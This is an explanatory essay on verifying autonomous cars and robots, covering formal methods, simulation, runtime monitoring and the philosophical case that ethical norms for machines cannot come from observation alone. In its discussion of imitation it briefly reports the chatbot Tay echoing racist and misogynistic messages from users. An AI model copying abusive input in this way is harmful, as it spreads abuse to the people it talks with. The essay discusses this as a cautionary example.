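# How ethical principles and empirical observation divide roles in verifying autonomous vehicles and robots

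## What verifying an autonomous system involves

Verifying an autonomous system means establishing that a machine that makes its own decisions, such as a driverless car, an inspection drone or a care robot, meets its stated requirements. Engineers have verified software and hardware for decades, and most of their methods carry over. But nobody can list in advance every situation such a machine will face, and some of its requirements concern conduct, such as whether it gives way, respects a patient's privacy, or breaks a rule when a sensible driver would. Deciding what those requirements ought to be is an ethical, legal or social matter, while checking whether a particular car or robot meets them depends on facts about its program, its sensors and brakes, and the places where it works.

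### Terms

An autonomous system is a machine that decides for itself how to reach its goals with little human intervention. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, notes that no definition is universally accepted and adds a complex, unpredictable environment to the usual criteria. This addition separates autonomous systems from automated ones. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without human intervention, but Leahy and colleagues call it automated because the plant controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict everything it does, including its decisions. Even a fairly simple machine counts as autonomous if it makes its own decisions in a complex environment.

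A requirement is something a system must do or be. A norm is an ethical, legal or social rule about what someone ought to do, ought not to do or may do. A normative requirement turns a norm into a condition that a particular system must meet. A specification is a requirement worded precisely enough for a proof or test to show whether it is met. Engineers often check a model instead of the system itself. A model is a simplified description, in mathematics or code, that keeps only the features relevant to the requirement.

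Verification establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation establishes that those are the right requirements for its purpose. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's questions for the two: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A system can meet its requirements without serving its purpose. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe an automated air traffic controller whose only requirement is to keep the airspace free of conflicts. It could meet that requirement, and so pass verification, by grounding every aircraft. They suggest also specifying how busy the system has to be, for instance by requiring it to grant take-off requests within a reasonable time.

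### A car at a crossing

Leahy and colleagues give an example of a rule for a driverless car: "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". They divide the car's task into perceiving the pedestrian, deciding what to do and executing the decision. Why the car should obey the rule at all is a fourth thing to settle.

The rule's authority comes from a norm, which may be traffic law or a general duty not to endanger people. Choosing ten feet over six also involves a judgement about how much room cars should leave pedestrians. Measurements can show how the risk of injury changes with distance, but they cannot settle that judgement alone, because no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to happen (the is-ought gap).

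Whether a car can see pedestrians is partly a normative question and partly a factual one. Someone has to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter, or a person standing at the kerb with no intention of crossing, and the answer depends on whom the rule is supposed to protect. Whether the cameras and recognition software detect those people is then a matter of fact. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), the report of a workshop of specialists in verification and robotics, describes a person pictured on the side of a moving bus. A car might mistake the picture for a person and infer that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

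When explicit rules decide whether a car stops, a verifier can check the decision by logic, without a road test. The verifier works out whether the program issues a command to brake in every case where it has registered a pedestrian ahead. A trained neural network has no readable rules to reason from, which is one reason Luckcuck recommends rule-based software for high-level decisions and would confine machine learning to jobs such as recognising objects in images.

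Whether the car does stop in time is a question of fact. A car moving at *v* metres per second, with a delay of *t* seconds before the brakes act and a steady deceleration of *a* metres per second squared, travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres before it halts. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 19.5 metres to stop, so it must register the pedestrian from roughly 23 metres away to leave ten feet to spare. If rain cuts the deceleration to 4, it must register the pedestrian from about 32 metres away. The algebra is certain, but the deceleration is an empirical fact about the tyres and the road surface, which a proof has to include as an environment assumption.

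Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. A car with faultless decision rules can still hit someone its cameras missed. Leahy and colleagues think verification may be feasible within any one level, but that it is difficult across levels. Recognition software works with patterns of pixels, the decision rules with propositions that are true or false, and the brakes with forces, and a claim about the whole car has to hold across all of them.

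### From design-time conditions to behaviour

The manufacturer of an ordinary car settles most legal and ethical conditions, such as lamp brightness and braking strength, before the first car leaves the factory. A human driver, whom the state has examined and licensed, handles the rest. Leahy and colleagues observe that engineers have always expected computer systems to be legal and ethical, but have treated this as a "non-functional" requirement, a quality of the product as a whole. Engineers dealt with it at design time and did not explicitly include it in verification. When software drives, whether the car behaves lawfully depends on the software's decisions at each crossing. The legal and ethical conditions therefore have to become functional requirements, which state what the system does in which circumstances, so that proofs and tests can check them.

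Engineers know roughly how to turn a safety expectation into requirements they can check. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Confirming this directly would mean putting unverified cars on the road for a long time, so engineers instead derive reliability figures for the sensors, actuators and control system that together would meet the target. The derivation also needs checking, and the method will have to change for machines that plan and interpret for themselves. For ethical and social expectations, the working group was still calling in 2024 for processes and standards even for writing the requirements.

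Fisher and colleagues propose starting with human licensing to find requirements for an autonomous system. Licensing leaves a lot out, though, because examiners take so much about people for granted. For example, no rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, and no examiner tests whether a candidate wants to stay alive. Requirements for software have to state such expectations explicitly.

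A certifier may also need to know why a system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that breaks the speed limit because it is wrong about the limit with one that breaks it because it has judged that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The two cars' speed records could be identical, so a requirement that permits only one of these actions has to cover the car's decision as well as its motion.

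Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, write that requirements come from regulators and standards bodies, designers who build in their own codes, and users with personal preferences. They found no single clear method for representing what all these people want. The difficulty seems to persist. In the 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues list social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements alongside safety and security, and say that they are often hard to capture in existing modelling languages.

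### How each method reaches a verdict

Some verification methods examine the program, some examine a model of it, and others examine the physical machine in the world. Formal verification, which consists mostly of theorem proving and model checking, shows by mathematical proof or exhaustive search that a program or model meets a specification.

In theorem proving, an engineer writes the system, the assumptions and the requirement as mathematical statements, then constructs a proof that the requirement follows. A program called a proof assistant checks each step. The proof is usually about a model of the system, though some tools work on program text. Since the reasoning is symbolic, one proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every combination of speed and distance. Luckcuck cites a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps a sufficient distance from fixed and moving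 obstacles. The software completed 85% of the steps in that proof automatically. When a proof attempt fails, the engineer has to work out whether the theorem is false or the proof was badly set up.

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model to see whether a requirement holds. The requirement is usually a formula in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". For the crossing, it might be "always, if the car has registered a pedestrian, a brake command follows". The search either confirms the requirement or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run from start-up to the violation, which makes debugging much easier. The number of states multiplies with each variable, however, and can soon become too large for any computer to search. A variant called program model checking searches the actual code, which is slower but removes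 the risk that the model and program differ. Luckcuck describes its use on software for flying a pilotless aircraft, which researchers checked against the UK's Rules of the Air for human pilots.

Simulation runs the system, often with its real control code, inside a virtual world of streets, sensors and people, and small checking programs mark each run as a pass or a fail. The test therefore covers the program together with a model of its surroundings. A simulator can run thousands of cases overnight, but they are still only a sample. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence, which applies equally to simulation. Still, Luckcuck reports a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which even a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test.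 Practitioners also seem to like the method. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed 34 people and found that simulation-based testing ranked first among methods for checking autonomous functions, at 20%, while automated analysis of models ranked last, at 3%.

In physical testing, people run the machine itself on a track, a road or a laboratory floor, measure what it does and compare that with the requirement. The evidence is direct because nobody has to model the brakes or the weather. However, each run takes time and money and may put someone in danger. Testers can cover far fewer cases than they could with a simulator, and rare events may never occur.

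Runtime monitoring continues after the machine goes into service. A runtime monitor is software that reads sensor and program values and reports whether they meet a stated condition at each moment. It examines only the current run. In a design that Luckcuck describes, engineers first used model checking to show that a vehicle always keeps a safe distance, given a model of the surrounding traffic. On the road, a monitor compares the real traffic with that model and triggers a safe stop if the two diverge. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor alone has narrow uses. It can detect that a car no longer slows as quickly as it should, but it cannot choose whether to brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether. Fisher and colleagues add that detection comes too late for any requirement that the system must never violate.

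### Three verdicts on one robot

Different verification methods can give different results for the same requirement. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot called BERT 2 that hands a table leg to a human co-worker. The robot should let go only when its sensors confirm that the person is looking, has a hand in place and is pulling. The paper sets two alternative requirements for the share of handovers that succeed, at least 95% or at least 60%. Probabilistic model checking gave a success rate very close to 100%. In simulation, 80 out of 100 handovers succeeded, and in experiments with ten volunteers and the physical robot, 88 out of 100 did.

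Each result was correct for the model that produced it. The formal model did not allow for the robot dropping the leg, and it let the sensors repeat readings until they got a good one. The simulator used placeholder physics and dropped the leg in a fifth of the runs, whereas the real gripper failed in 3 trials out of 100. After the team corrected both models, the formal one gave 88.0% and the simulator 87.8%, so the robot passed at a 60% threshold and failed at a 95% threshold.

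That agreement overstates the simulator's accuracy, as the team acknowledges, because they had tuned both models to failure rates from the physical trials. Running 500 more simulations provided more independent evidence, as the control code crashed once, a fault that had not appeared in the physical trials.

### The conditions a verdict covers

The 88% also holds only for what Webster and colleagues call the typical use case. Their volunteers had practised until they succeeded three times running, and were trying to make the handover work. Vehicle engineers call such limits the operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as road type, weather and time of day, in which a system's makers intend it to work. A finding that the car obeys the crossing rule might cover mapped city streets in dry daylight but not show whether the car obeys it on a country lane at night.

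Farrell and colleagues say that many autonomous systems now in use are reliable only within limits of this kind, and that the limits are often a deliberate and appropriate choice. Such limits suit roads, which are fairly orderly. Leahy and colleagues expect more trouble with machines that work in homes, where situations vary in different ways and engineers do not yet know how to describe the domain formally.

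Regulators have begun to require several kinds of evidence together. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposed technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, monitor their vehicles after deployment, and write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Farrell and colleagues consider it still an open question how to combine such different results into one defensible argument. When one team proves something about a car's decision rules and another tests its cameras, it may be unclear whether both have verified the same property.

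## Why observation alone cannot supply the norms

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) argues that ethical principles have to fix the conditions a machine must meet, and that observation can only find out whether those conditions hold. A carmaker might try to decide from observation alone how much room its cars should leave pedestrians. It could film a few million encounters between drivers and pedestrians, train the car to do what the drivers did, and then verify the car by checking that it behaves like them. The paper argues that procedures of this kind cannot establish that a machine behaves as it ought to.

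Kim and colleagues write about value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They think "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer or ethical principles that someone could defend. Surveys and recordings are a good way to learn about preferences, but Kim and colleagues deny that this evidence can show which principles are right.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

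1. No valid argument leads from facts alone to an "ought" (the is-ought gap).
2. Records of what people do, prefer or believe are facts, and this includes records of what they believe to be right.
3. A bridging premise, "machines ought to reflect observed human values", would connect such records to norms, but it is unacceptable as it stands.
4. So the norms for a machine need a justification that does not come from observation.

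A weak version of the conclusion follows even without the claim about the bridging premise. Any premise that connects facts to norms is itself a norm, so at least one norm must come from somewhere other than observation. Kim and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in their scheme, learning from data does "none of the normative work" and principles from ethical theory do all of it. To support this, they have to reject both crude imitation and modest bridging premises that would let observation fill in most of the details, such as "machines ought to follow rules that a fair vote has settled".

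### Can an "ought" follow from facts?

David Hume raised the problem in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals would reason for a while about God or human affairs and then suddenly start drawing conclusions about what people ought to do. He said that "ought" expresses a "new relation", and that these writers should explain how it could follow from statements of an entirely different kind.

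G. E. Moore coined the term "naturalistic fallacy" in 1903 for the mistake of defining goodness as some natural property, such as being pleasant. Someone who knows that a thing is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, so Moore concluded that the two words cannot mean the same. Kim and his co-authors, like many people, use the term for Hume's problem, which is slightly different. If "right" simply meant "what most people approve of", a large enough survey could establish what is right, but Moore's argument rules out that kind of definition. Some philosophers nonetheless hold that moral facts are natural facts of some kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes. Even if they are right, that would not help the carmaker much, because filming drivers would not reveal which natural facts are the moral ones.

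In its simplest form, Hume's thesis is false. In 1960 the philosopher A. N. Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid because "A" always entails "A or B". In *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, Singer (2015) excludes such counterexamples by limiting the thesis to "relevantly normative" conclusions, which have substantive implications for what ought to happen in the situations the premises describe. Prior's conclusion has none, since anyone who accepts his premise learns nothing about how to treat New Zealanders. Kim and his co-authors adopt Singer's formulation.

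Singer proves the restricted thesis by treating the content of a sentence as the set of pairs ⟨*w*, *n*⟩ at which it is true, where *w* is a way the world could be and *n* is a complete standard of conduct. A sentence is factual if its truth depends only on *w*. Suppose a survey finds that most drivers in a town do not stop for people waiting at the kerb. The finding eliminates every world in which most of them stop, but each remaining world is still paired with standards that require stopping and standards that permit driving on. A valid conclusion must be true at every pair where the premises are true, so it cannot eliminate any more pairs. Someone undecided about whether drivers ought to stop will still be undecided after accepting the conclusion.

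The proof covers only deductive arguments. Singer leaves open whether something similar holds for inductive arguments, whose premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. This limitation matters because machine learning is inductive, as Kim and colleagues say themselves. The theorem does not rule out using people's observed judgements as evidence about what is right. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* goes further and defends the view that moral beliefs get their justification exclusively from non-moral ones. Magnus and Mandle, in *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There*, compare the gap to the problem of induction and conclude that whether to recognise a gap is a practical matter, with an answer that varies by question.

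### Searle's promise

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to deduce what someone ought to do from statements of fact. In his example, Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Searle infers in turn that Jones has promised to pay, that he has placed himself under an obligation to pay, that he is under that obligation, and that he ought to pay. He supports each step with either an empirical premise, such as that Jones was speaking seriously and not acting in a play, or what he regards as a truth about meaning, such as that promising is undertaking an obligation.

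Searle also needs to assume that other things are equal, since a promise can lapse or give way to something more urgent. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden discusses Thomson and Thomson's objection that this assumption is itself moral, because it amounts to saying that Jones has no weightier duty. Searle replies that other things are equal whenever nobody can in fact give a reason to the contrary. If that reply fails, he would move the clause into the conclusion, since "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement. Pigden agrees that the objection is not fatal.

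Pigden thinks another objection, from R. M. Hare, does succeed. A person can understand promising and still reject the whole institution, as the philosopher William Godwin did in 1793. Godwin thought people should do what is just whether or not they have promised to. Pigden compares promising to duelling. When the Duke of Wellington challenged the Earl of Winchelsea, the rules of duelling required Winchelsea to fight or apologise, but it does not follow that he had a moral duty to do either. Likewise, the facts about Jones show only that he ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*. The dispute continued in *Facts, Promising and Obligation* (1975), which accepts that promises entail obligations but denies that purely factual grounds can establish that someone has promised. Butchard and D'Amico defend Searle in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* (2018) and think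 critics have often misunderstood him.

Pigden's answer fits traffic law well. A verifier can work out from the text of the law and the colour of a light that a car ought to stop according to the rules of the road. To conclude that it ought to stop, without qualification, the verifier needs the further premise that cars ought to follow those rules. Most people would accept this premise with some exceptions, perhaps for a car that can avoid an accident only by speeding. Once someone accepts a general norm like this, facts about the law can supply many specific ones.

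### What the data record

The claim that data on behaviour and opinion are facts seems less controversial. Spizzirri (2025) argues in *The Specification Trap* that these facts are also rather uninformative. A person may choose option A over option B because of a deep ethical commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding of the options, and the record of the choice is the same in each case. In his view, more records of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity.

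Labelled data are harder to classify as purely factual. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, a reply to Kim and his co-authors, doubts that anyone can separate facts from values as cleanly as they do. Perfect recognition software might distinguish humans from everything else, but philosophers disagree about what makes something a person in the moral sense, and McDonald suspects that the notion may be purely normative. If so, a data set in which annotators have marked "persons", or "rude" overtaking, is not purely factual. This would make it harder to divide principles from observations, but norms still could not come from data alone, because the normative content came from whoever wrote the labelling instructions, and those choices need defending too.

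### Imitation: Tay and the wheelchair

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, call the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values "unacceptable on its face". Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. A designer can keep bad behaviour out of the training data, but then the machine's norms come from the designer's principles, not from observation. Their earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), argues that the premise is also self-defeating, because people do not want to have the values they observe in others. This objection seems stronger against copying what people do than against copying what they believe. If people disapprove of their own cheating, a machine that reflected their beliefs would not cheat. The 2021 paper concedes that the premise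 would make the argument valid, and says only that the same problem arises when someone asks what justifies the premise.

The standard example of imitation without a filter is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft built to learn conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft immediately ended the experiment. Kim and colleagues say the case shows the practical downside of the naturalistic fallacy. Strictly speaking, neither Tay nor Microsoft seems to have committed it. Tay drew no conclusions about what it ought to say, and Microsoft evidently did not accept its users' conduct as a standard, or it would have left Tay running. The fallacy would be to argue that Tay's messages were acceptable because they resembled the users' messages. A test that scored Tay on that resemblance would have relied on this argument and given Tay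 a passing score.

Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. Kim and colleagues think this avoids the fallacy of deriving norms from observation alone, because the designers applied ethical principles when they chose the training set. On a crowded New York street, they say, the same method could have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people. But if the designers chose those pedestrians for convenience, they applied no ethical principle, and the wheelchair learned good behavior only by luck.

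Keeping right is a convention. Neither side is morally better, but a wheelchair that keeps left where everyone else keeps right will get in people's way. A general duty not to obstruct or endanger others is therefore a reason to follow the local custom, which the wheelchair has to learn by observing people. The same duty is a reason not to copy jostling, even where it is common.

### Voting: the Moral Machine

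The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot save everyone. By 2019 it had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses it to illustrate a common complaint among philosophers that ethics should not be based on data about how people behave. Whether someone makes this mistake with the Moral Machine depends on how they use the responses.

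One group of researchers assumed that respondents weighed outcomes, and used Bayesian statistics to infer how much value they implicitly placed on each characteristic of the victims, such as being young or old. They then combined the individual results into a distribution for each region. Kim and colleagues find no fallacy in this, because the researchers were describing how people make such decisions and said they weren't prescribing anything. A manufacturer would commit the fallacy by programming a region's weights into cars simply because people there held them. If those people valued the lives of an ethnic minority less, that bias would be programmed into the cars too. Leaving race and ethnicity out of the scenarios avoids that outcome, but Kim and colleagues point out that doing so was an ethical choice. They conclude that the resulting values neither accurately describe the culture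 nor provide an ethically grounded standard.

Noothigattu and others treated the responses as votes. Kim and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as an argument with two premises: people collectively gave a certain option the most points, and the option with the most points is right. The conclusion that this option is right follows validly, and they question only the second premise. A year later they went further and doubted whether any method that aggregates preferences can escape the fallacy. Their earlier verdict seems better, since an argument with an explicit norm among its premises does not derive an "ought" from facts alone. But the later paper has a good objection to the norm itself. Classical utilitarians want to maximise something intrinsically valuable, such as happiness, whereas the "utilities" in these models measure what people prefer, possibly out of prejudice. Noothigattu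 and his co-authors claimed only that their system could make "credible" decisions.

Kim and colleagues grant that voting may be the best way to make political decisions but call it notoriously flawed as a moral tool. They cite Pennsylvania, where a constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. The example is strong evidence against the premise that majorities are always right. It is weaker evidence against the premise that carmakers ought to follow rules made by a fair procedure that respects everyone's basic rights, since a vote to disenfranchise other people would not meet that standard.

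On this weaker premise, the outcome has authority, though it may be morally mistaken. Many people would justify traffic law in roughly this way. Someone still has to defend the procedure and decide which rights it may not override, and a survey cannot do either. Once that is done, however, a record of what the procedure decided could settle a good deal about how a car ought to behave. The strong conclusion, that observation contributes nothing to the norms, therefore seems to need more argument than Kim and his co-authors give it.

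### Expert judgement: GenEth

GenEth, a program by Anderson and Anderson, learned from professional ethicists instead of the public. The ethicists judged how far each option in a case satisfied or violated certain duties, and which option was preferable. The program then derived a principle from these judgments using inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. The Andersons justified this approach by citing the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science.

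Kim and colleagues see two ways to interpret GenEth's reliance on experts' intuitions, and it avoids the fallacy on both. The Andersons may be assuming that these intuitions usually conform to valid principles. Testing that empirical claim would require another way to identify valid principles, and anyone who had one could use those principles directly. Or the Andersons may share Ross's view that rightness is a "non-natural" property that people can discern by careful reflection, in which case they are not inferring norms from natural facts. Kim and colleagues find such properties mysterious and add that thoughtful experts often disagree.

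Kim and colleagues cite studies in which bias and irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, affected professional ethicists' judgements as much as those of lay people. This is a good reason not to trust one ethicist's verdict on one case, but a weaker reason to ignore a verdict that many ethicists share after seeing the cases in different orders. Most of the people who develop and defend general principles are also professional ethicists.

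Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, gives judgements about cases a more limited role. A person starts with the moral judgements they are most confident about and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the two fit together. The corresponding bridging premise would be that machines ought to follow the principles this process produces. Kim and colleagues would probably resist this premise, since they warn that an intuition is not a valid argument. But McDonald's criticism of their principles relies on such judgements about cases.

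### Whose principles?

Kim and his co-authors use three principles. Roughly, an agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way, its action must produce at least as much welfare as any other ethical option, and it must not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent. McDonald imagines a future in which everyone drives an autonomous vehicle and has agreed that, in an unavoidable crash, a car may veer towards pedestrians if there are fewer of them than passengers. Everyone could follow this policy, it saves the most lives, and the victims agreed to it in advance, so it appears to satisfy all three principles. McDonald thinks it is still wrong because it treats bystanders merely as a means to save the passengers, and he would give more weight to Kant's rule against doing so.

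Anyone persuaded by this example has revised a set of principles because of a judgement about a case. One could instead keep the principles and reject the judgement. Kim and colleagues might accept the policy, because they hold that informed consent to a risk can make interference ethical, as when a volunteer in a medical trial falls ill from an experimental drug.

Kim and his co-authors say that they do not attempt to defend the three principles they have chosen, and that the list is not exhaustive. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, is the most plausible basis for machine ethics. Spizzirri, following Isaiah Berlin, thinks that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no way of weighting them is correct. If disagreement among ethicists counts against using their verdicts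 as training data, their disagreement about principles is presumably a problem for Kim and his co-authors too.

*Against Coercion* (2026) describes two ways an AI system might come to share human morality without its designers specifying it. If moral truths are objective, humans and machines could discover the same ones, just as both can follow a mathematical proof. But moral philosophers have nothing comparable to mathematicians' broad agreement on what counts as a proof. The other possibility is convergent evolution, in which a machine adopts the moral values that evolved in humans. Kim and colleagues argue against proposals of this kind that a norm is not valid just because it evolved.

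Norms still need to be justified, but the points above limit what a verifier can claim. A verifier can correctly find that a car complies with a principle whichever ethical theory is true, but the further claim that the car behaves ethically will convince only people who accept that principle. This often hardly matters, because all the main theories agree that a car should not run someone over to save its passenger a minute, but it does matter in cases like McDonald's, where the theories disagree.

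### Acquiring norms and justifying them

In machine ethics, Allen, Wallach and Smit had already recommended hybrids of top-down approaches, in which programmers build ethical principles into a machine, and bottom-up approaches, in which the machine learns norms from experience.

Their distinction concerns how a machine acquires its norms, whereas Kim and his co-authors ask what justifies them. A programmer who writes the rule "spare the younger person" into a car solely because a survey favoured it commits the fallacy, even though the method is top-down. A trainer can work bottom-up and avoid the fallacy by rewarding a robot for behaviour that she has independent reasons to think right. Kim and colleagues compare such training to what parents do with children and accept that it has practical advantages, but deny that it amounts to genuine ethical reasoning.

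Boyles (2024), in *Can't bottom-up artificial moral agents make moral judgements?*, applies Hume's problem to machines. He suggests that the apparent moral judgements of bottom-up systems may lack good moral grounding, because these systems form their moral ideas by collecting facts from their environment. He may be right about the machine's own reasoning, but this is less of a problem for verification, because the people who set a requirement can justify it themselves and a verifier can check the learned behaviour against it.

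In 2017, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed another hybrid, in which a machine would learn by inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers people's preferences from their behaviour, while explicit ethical rules constrained what it learned. Kim and colleagues largely agree with this approach, and in 2021 they described their own principles as constraints, although in 2019 they had denied that principles work that way. But they ask what the machine would still learn within the constraints. If it learns norms, the is-ought gap reappears, and if it learns facts, those facts alone cannot establish what it ought to do.

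Combining explicit rules with learned preferences seems to avoid this dilemma. For example, explicit rules could fix how far from a pedestrian the car must stop, while the car learns from its passengers how gently they like it to brake when it has room to spare. The passengers' preferences are facts, but the car ought to respect them because of a further norm, that passengers may choose among safe options. Someone has to state and defend that norm, but they don't have to derive the right style of braking from ethical theory.

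## Deriving test propositions from ethical principles

Kim and colleagues write each of their three principles as a formula with two gaps, one for an action and one for the reasons behind it. A designer fills in the gaps to check whether a car may behave in a certain way. This produces a test proposition, an empirical statement that must be true for the behaviour to be ethical. Surveys, measurements or a trained model can then provide evidence for or against it.

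### Action plans

An action plan is a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". In symbols:

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

Here a is the agent, A(a) is the action, and C(a) is everything the agent counts as a reason for it, joined by "and". The arrow means that the agent regards C(a) as justifying A(a), not that A(a) follows logically from C(a). An earlier version of the method, in Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, also requires the reasons to be jointly sufficient and individually necessary, so the agent would act whenever all of them held and might not act if one were missing.

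The tests apply to reasons because they rest on a theory of what an action is. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, contrasts a mosquito's bite with a person holding their breath to stop hiccups. Both have biological causes, but the second can also be explained by reasons: hiccups are annoying, and people say that holding your breath stops them. Reasons do not depend on who has them, so anyone who thinks certain reasons justify an action for themselves must accept that the same reasons justify it for everyone in the same position. All three principles rely on this "universality of reason".

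In their driving examples, Kim and colleagues treat the software's designer as the agent, so the car does not need reasons of its own. They ask whether the designer could justify giving the car a particular rule.

### Two operators

The formulas add two operators to ordinary logic. P(S) means that it is physically possible for the statement S to be true. ◇ₐS means that agent a can rationally believe S, in the sense that rationality does not require a to deny it. The related symbol □ₐS means that rationality requires a to believe S, so ◇ₐS is the same as ¬□ₐ¬S, where ¬ means "not".

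The two operators usually appear together. ◇ₐP(S) means "a can rationally believe that S is physically possible". A driver travelling at 30 miles an hour on a dry road can rationally believe that it is possible to stop within 50 metres, but not within 5.

### Generalization: the siren on every trip

An action plan is generalizable if and only if

◇ₐP( ∀x( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

where ∀x means "for every agent x" and ∧ means "and". In words, a can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while a's own reasons still held and a still acted on them. Kim and colleagues introduce the principle with a shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it.

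In the first traffic case, C(a) is "an ambulance under a's control can reach its destination sooner by using its siren and lights", and A(a) is "a directs the ambulance to use them". Because C(a) does not mention an emergency, the plan covers every trip. Substituting C(a) and A(a) gives the test proposition that a can rationally believe siren and lights would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. If most drivers would ignore sirens misused in this way, that is evidence that the proposition is false and the plan unethical.

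To settle this, someone would have to observe how drivers respond when sirens rarely signal an emergency. Filming ordinary traffic won't show this, because sirens there usually do signal one. A researcher could ask drivers what they would do, as Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft, or compare cities that differ in how freely crews use their sirens. Adding "and a patient's life is in danger" to the reasons creates a different plan, which seems to pass easily because drivers already give way to ambulances that follow it.

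### Utility: pulling out without a gap

The second principle compares the action with its alternatives. With C(a) and A(a) shortened to C and A, it reads:

◇ₐ∀A′( E(C, A′) → u(C, A) ≥ u(C, A′) )

The function u measures an action's net expected utility in the given circumstances, summed over everyone it affects. A′ is any alternative action, and E(C, A′) means that a could do A′ in those circumstances and that doing so would satisfy the other two principles. The whole formula means that a can rationally believe that no otherwise ethical alternative would produce more utility. Because the standard is what a can rationally expect, a careful choice is not wrong just because it turns out badly.

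Restricting the comparison to otherwise ethical options prevents benefits to many people from outweighing a violation of one person's autonomy. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that could raise its share price by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. To rule this out, a system like GenEth, which scores each option against several duties, would have to increase the penalty for violating her autonomy as the number of shareholders grew, reaching −10,001 if ten thousand people stood to gain. The restricted principle excludes jailing her from the comparison because it fails the autonomy test.

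In the second traffic case, a driver on a side street can join a main road by moving into the traffic without waiting for a gap. In some parts of the world, drivers on the main road expect this and make room, but in others they consider it wrong and aren't ready for it, so a crash could result. In those places, waiting for a gap has the higher expected utility and the test proposition is false. Kim and colleagues would determine which expectation holds locally by collecting popular views about acceptable driving. They add that people may expect different conduct from machines than from human drivers, so a survey about human drivers might give the wrong answer for a driverless car.

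Even complete information about how drivers behave would not settle the comparison. Suppose pulling out saves ten seconds and adds a one in 100,000 chance of a crash. Pulling out then has the higher expected utility only if a crash is less bad than a million seconds of delay, or about twelve days. Measurements can supply the ten seconds and the probability, but deciding how many days of delay are as bad as a crash requires a value judgement. McDonald complains that the method comes with no explanation of what utility means or how a machine would measure it. Until someone chooses a utility function, this test proposition is not purely factual.

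### Autonomy: pulling someone out of a car's path

The third principle forbids a plan if reason compels the agent to believe that it is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. The argument again starts from the universality of reason. An agent that overrides another agent's plan for certain reasons has to accept that its own plan could be overridden for the same reasons, and so it ends up deciding not to do what it has decided to do.

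Agent a's plan is consistent with agent b's plan, which has reasons C′(b) and action A′(b), when

◇ₐP( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ¬□ₐP( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

where ∨ means "or". The left half means that a can rationally believe that both actions could happen. The right half means that a can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together, in which case the plans never collide.

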